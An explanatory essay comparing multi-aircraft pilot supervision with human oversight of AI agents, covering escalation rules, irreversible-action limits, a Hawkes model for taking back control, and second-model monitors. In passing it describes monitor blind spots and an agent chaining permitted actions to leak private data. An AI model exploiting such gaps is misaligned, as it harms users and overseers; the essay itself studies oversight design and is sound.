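*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) recommends a similar structure for AI agents. Since nobody can check every plan an agent might produce, a small trusted program outside the agent should block unsafe actions. This works well for limits that software can test, such as a maximum payment. It's much harder to write a limit that stops an agent from misreading a contract.

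### Showing what comes next

A display of the automation's next steps could reveal a misunderstanding before the aircraft acts on it and save the supervisor from reconstructing what the aircraft was doing. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan tested this by giving some participants a timeline of each drone's upcoming tasks and others the same information in a table. People with the timeline answered messages faster, which suggests they had more attention to spare, but their drones did not spend significantly less time waiting during interactions.

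Participants who also got predictions of busy periods became absorbed in the schedule, so showing the supervisor the next few actions may be better than inviting them to reorganise the next hour.

*M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, by Shively and Sadler, outlines an assistant designed by NASA that would go further and show predicted outcomes, its reasoning and its confidence. The extra information could help a supervisor judge a proposed diversion, but it could also make a wrong proposal more convincing, as the clearer display did with a web agent's wrong answers.

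Claude Code users reject agents' plans much more often than single actions, which suggests that people examine plans more critically. However, a learned agent may change its plan after reading a new file, whereas an autopilot normally makes the turn it displays. Software could pause the agent when it departs from the approved plan, but if the rule is too strict, the agent will stop constantly.

### One command for many vehicles

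When a vertiport closes, a supervisor might spend two minutes diverting each of 12 aircraft, or 24 minutes in total. If software prepared all 12 diversions, the supervisor could spend two minutes choosing the plan and ten seconds checking each aircraft, or four minutes in total.

NASA researchers call such prepared responses "plays", after the set moves in American football. In one of their simulations, people using plays reacted faster, hit more targets and reported less workload than people using individual tools. *GURU* (2026) describes a DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, even in trials without communications or GPS. NASA has proposed fleet-wide plays for air taxis, including one that lands every aircraft in an airspace emergency. NASA distinguishes such shared events from many separate ones, which would still need separate responses.

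A wrong command can now affect the whole fleet, so the software should show the expected result for each aircraft before the supervisor confirms the command, and leave out any aircraft that don't fit the plan. If there is time, the supervisor could also try the command on one aircraft first.

The same approach suits AI agents. One command could pause every agent that uses a faulty database or remove their permission to send email. Giving them all a new instruction is riskier because they may all misread it in the same way.

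### Handing a vehicle to a colleague

A colleague can shorten the queue by taking over an aircraft, but the handoff takes time. *FleetScape* (2026) describes changes of control as among the most demanding moments in supervisory control. The person taking over may not know what has been happening or misunderstand what the automation is set to do.

*Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications* (Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues) tested how operators hand vehicles to a colleague in a NASA simulation. Operators handed vehicles over more often when more things went wrong, and when software helped them choose and group the vehicles. The software also made them feel they could take longer to resolve a problem. Taking longer could lead to more careful decisions, but it also leaves the colleague with extra vehicles for longer.

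Sources differ on which aircraft a supervisor should hand off when one is in trouble. The pilots Wolter and Davikoff consulted mostly preferred to keep the troubled aircraft and hand off the others, because a normal flight is quicker to explain. They made an exception when the normal flight was in busy airspace and the troubled one was in a calmer area. Aptima reports that NASA's Langley centre instead plans to hand off the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it.

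When one aircraft has trouble, whether the supervisor should hand over that aircraft or the others may depend on how many they are supervising. Suppose a handover takes 20 seconds for a normal flight and 90 seconds for a troubled one. With three aircraft, handing over the two normal ones takes 40 seconds, so keeping the troubled one is quicker. With six, handing over the five normal ones takes 100 seconds, so handing over the troubled one is slightly quicker.

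The experts also identified several ways to make handoffs less confusing:

- Supervisors who cover the same region sit together, so they already know its weather and traffic.
- Software estimates everyone's workload and suggests who could take the aircraft, but that person can refuse.
- A checklist fills itself in with the aircraft's position, clearances and faults, and the supervisors verify it.
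- Planned handoffs take place in quiet areas, before the first call to the next controller.

These are opinions rather than measured results, and the experts could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other. That would need to be settled for air taxis, because Boeing's plan makes the supervisor legally responsible. Adding a person can also create new mistakes. At the 2025 meeting, Andrew Hately of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol said some drone operations had become confused when they went from one operator to two without clear roles.

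The experts were not keen on standby pilots, because paying people to wait would reduce the savings. But if a storm keeps every supervisor busy, a standby pilot may be the only person free to accept a handoff.

An AI agent is easier to hand over than an aircraft in one respect, because a person can usually pause it first. The new supervisor still has to learn what the agent was asked to do and which results someone has already checked. A short running record of decisions, which the aviation experts also suggested, would help more than a complete log.

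### Messages instead of radio calls

Text messages save time only if they are quicker to handle than speech. In NASA's queue model, a pilot supervising ten air taxis is busy 68 per cent of the time when each radio call takes 14 seconds. If half of the calls became text messages that took five seconds each, the pilot would be busy 46 per cent of the time. If messages took as long as calls, the figure would stay at 68 per cent. NASA's 2022 trial found no significant drop in workload with datalink, which replaces radio calls with text, so this change may not be enough to let one pilot supervise more aircraft.

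Software could save more time by turning a controller's message into a command that the supervisor only has to confirm. But supervisors may confirm commands without reading them, and they would no longer overhear calls between the controller and other aircraft. Controllers would probably still need to give urgent instructions by voice.

*Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* explores a more radical change, in which technology and preapproved areas would let aircraft fly without routine air traffic control services. It also considers handing an aircraft over to a dedicated pilot when necessary, but makes no recommendation.

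AI agents don't use radio, but they could make their requests quicker to read by always stating the proposed action, what it affects and whether it is reversible.

### Limits on irreversible actions

A company can prevent some of an AI agent's worst mistakes by controlling what the agent may do alone. Foster suggests that agents should prefer reversible actions and need a stronger justification for irreversible ones. An agent might freely edit a copy of a database but need a person's approval to change the live version. It could also draft an email that the company's software would hold for ten minutes before sending.

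These limits don't make errors rarer, but they allow a longer neglect time because an unattended agent can do less damage. They depend on someone classifying the actions correctly. Changing a price on a website is easy to undo, but customers may order at the wrong price before anyone notices. An agent can also combine permitted actions in a harmful way, for example by copying private data into a file and then making the file public.

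### When an agent should ask

Escalation rules determine when an agent must stop and ask a person. They need to send serious decisions to the supervisor without producing so many requests that the supervisor starts approving them without reading. Six agents that each asked once every ten minutes would produce 36 requests an hour, on top of any finished work the supervisor had to check.

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They might approve some actions, watch others as they happen, and review routine results in batches, with help from AI. The report also recommends giving an agent more freedom only after it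 has performed reliably.

The companion report also says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. It cites a Singapore government framework that requires approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond limits the user has set. Software outside the agent can recognise many irreversible actions, such as deletions and payments. Unusual behaviour is harder to define, and an agent that doesn't realise it has misunderstood a task has no reason to ask for approval.

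### When to take control back

Even an agent that asks at the right moments may start making mistakes that lead to more mistakes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily makes another more likely. A simplified version is

incident rate = base rate + sum of (a × e^(−bt)) over past incidents,

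where t is the time since an incident, a is how much it raises the rate at first, and b is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose an agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.4, an effect that halves every hour. Just after an incident, the expected rate is 0.5 an hour, five times the usual level. After three quiet hours, it is back to 0.15. A person might therefore take over after the incident and return control a few hours later.

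Yan and colleagues found that knowing about past incidents in records of coding agents improved predictions of later ones. Their analysis, which they describe as exploratory, covered 78 sessions with 52 incidents. They then used a simulation to train software that decides when to switch control between the person and the AI. The software scored better on quality, risk and costs combined than leaving either one in charge throughout.

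The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When incidents had half their normal effect on later ones, the person was in control for 0.9 per cent of the time in simulations that began with the AI in charge. This rose to 46.4 per cent at the normal strength and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25 per cent below the baseline to 25 per cent above it cut the person's share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. The model can make the trade-off between serious errors and staff time explicit, but a company still has to decide how much each matters.

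The model also assumes that someone notices incidents promptly. If a series of failures went unnoticed, it would treat that period as free of incidents and recommend giving the agent more freedom. It isn't designed for emergencies either, because it sets the probability of a switch at each moment rather than stopping the agent immediately.

### A second model that screens the work

A second AI model could check an agent's work and pass only suspicious results to the supervisor. In the earlier example, ten minutes of checking per result cut the fan-out from 6 to 2.4. If the second model flags one result in five, the average checking time falls to two minutes and the fan-out rises to 4.3.

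When a second model flags an agent's results for the supervisor to check, mistakes in the unflagged results can get through, however carefully the supervisor checks the flagged ones. More get through if the second model tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent.

The supervisor may also come to rely on the screening and assume that unflagged results are correct. A company could measure how much the second model misses by having people check a random sample of those results, though this would use up some of the time that the screening saves. If the second model flagged 20 results out of 100, checking one in ten of the other 80 would add eight checks.

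### Raising the ratio step by step

A company could start with one person per aircraft. At each step, it would count the exceptions, record how long urgent ones wait, and test how many failures supervisors miss. It would raise the ratio only if all three stayed within limits set beforehand. The figures below are illustrative and assume that each aircraft has two exceptions an hour, each taking one minute.

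| Measure | Limit | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per supervisor per hour | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Exceptions that wait more than 30 seconds | 3% | 0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Test failures missed | 10% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

This company would stay at 1:2. Its supervisors could handle the number of exceptions at 1:3 and would still notice enough failures, but too many aircraft would have to wait. It could try 1:3 again after making the exceptions quicker to resolve.

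Parts of this procedure follow existing aviation practice. In 1985, the FAA began letting twin-engined airliners fly routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes for airlines and engines with good enough records. Aptima reports that Canada's regulator moves from research to special approvals and then to general rules. In Europe, the limit on how many drones one pilot may supervise depends on the expected workload, including when things go wrong. One pilot typically supervises four drones, though some operators have reached ten per pilot on flights beyond the pilot's sight.

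One proposal is to decide whether a person can supervise more aircraft based on how many test failures they miss. Airport security already uses similar tests, in which baggage scanners insert pictures of fake weapons to check whether screeners notice them. An air taxi company could show a supervisor a false battery reading, as long as the software revealed the test before any command reached the aircraft.

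To show with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 10 per cent of test failures, the company would need 29 tests in a row without a miss. For a limit of 1 per cent, it would need 299, which ten supervisors could complete in about a month at one test per shift. The tests might also keep supervisors more alert, but they would include only failures that engineers had thought of. There is no accepted method yet for validating multi-aircraft operations. NASA's working group planned to develop a white paper on the subject at its March 2026 meeting, according to Commercial UAV News.

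Each person should also supervise fewer aircraft when conditions worsen. Boeing already plans for ratios of 1:1 or 1:2 where conditions require them, but switching quickly is difficult. A fleet of 30 aircraft needs 10 supervisors at 1:3 and 30 at 1:1, so a company with no extra supervisors on standby would have to ground 20 aircraft before a storm arrived.

The ratio should also drop when the software changes, because the earlier measurements may no longer apply. This requirement would be hardest on companies that use AI agents, because they would need separate measurements for each kind of task and model developers often release new versions within months. If a company changed models every month but needed six weeks of tests to move beyond one agent per person, it would never be able to assign two agents to one person.
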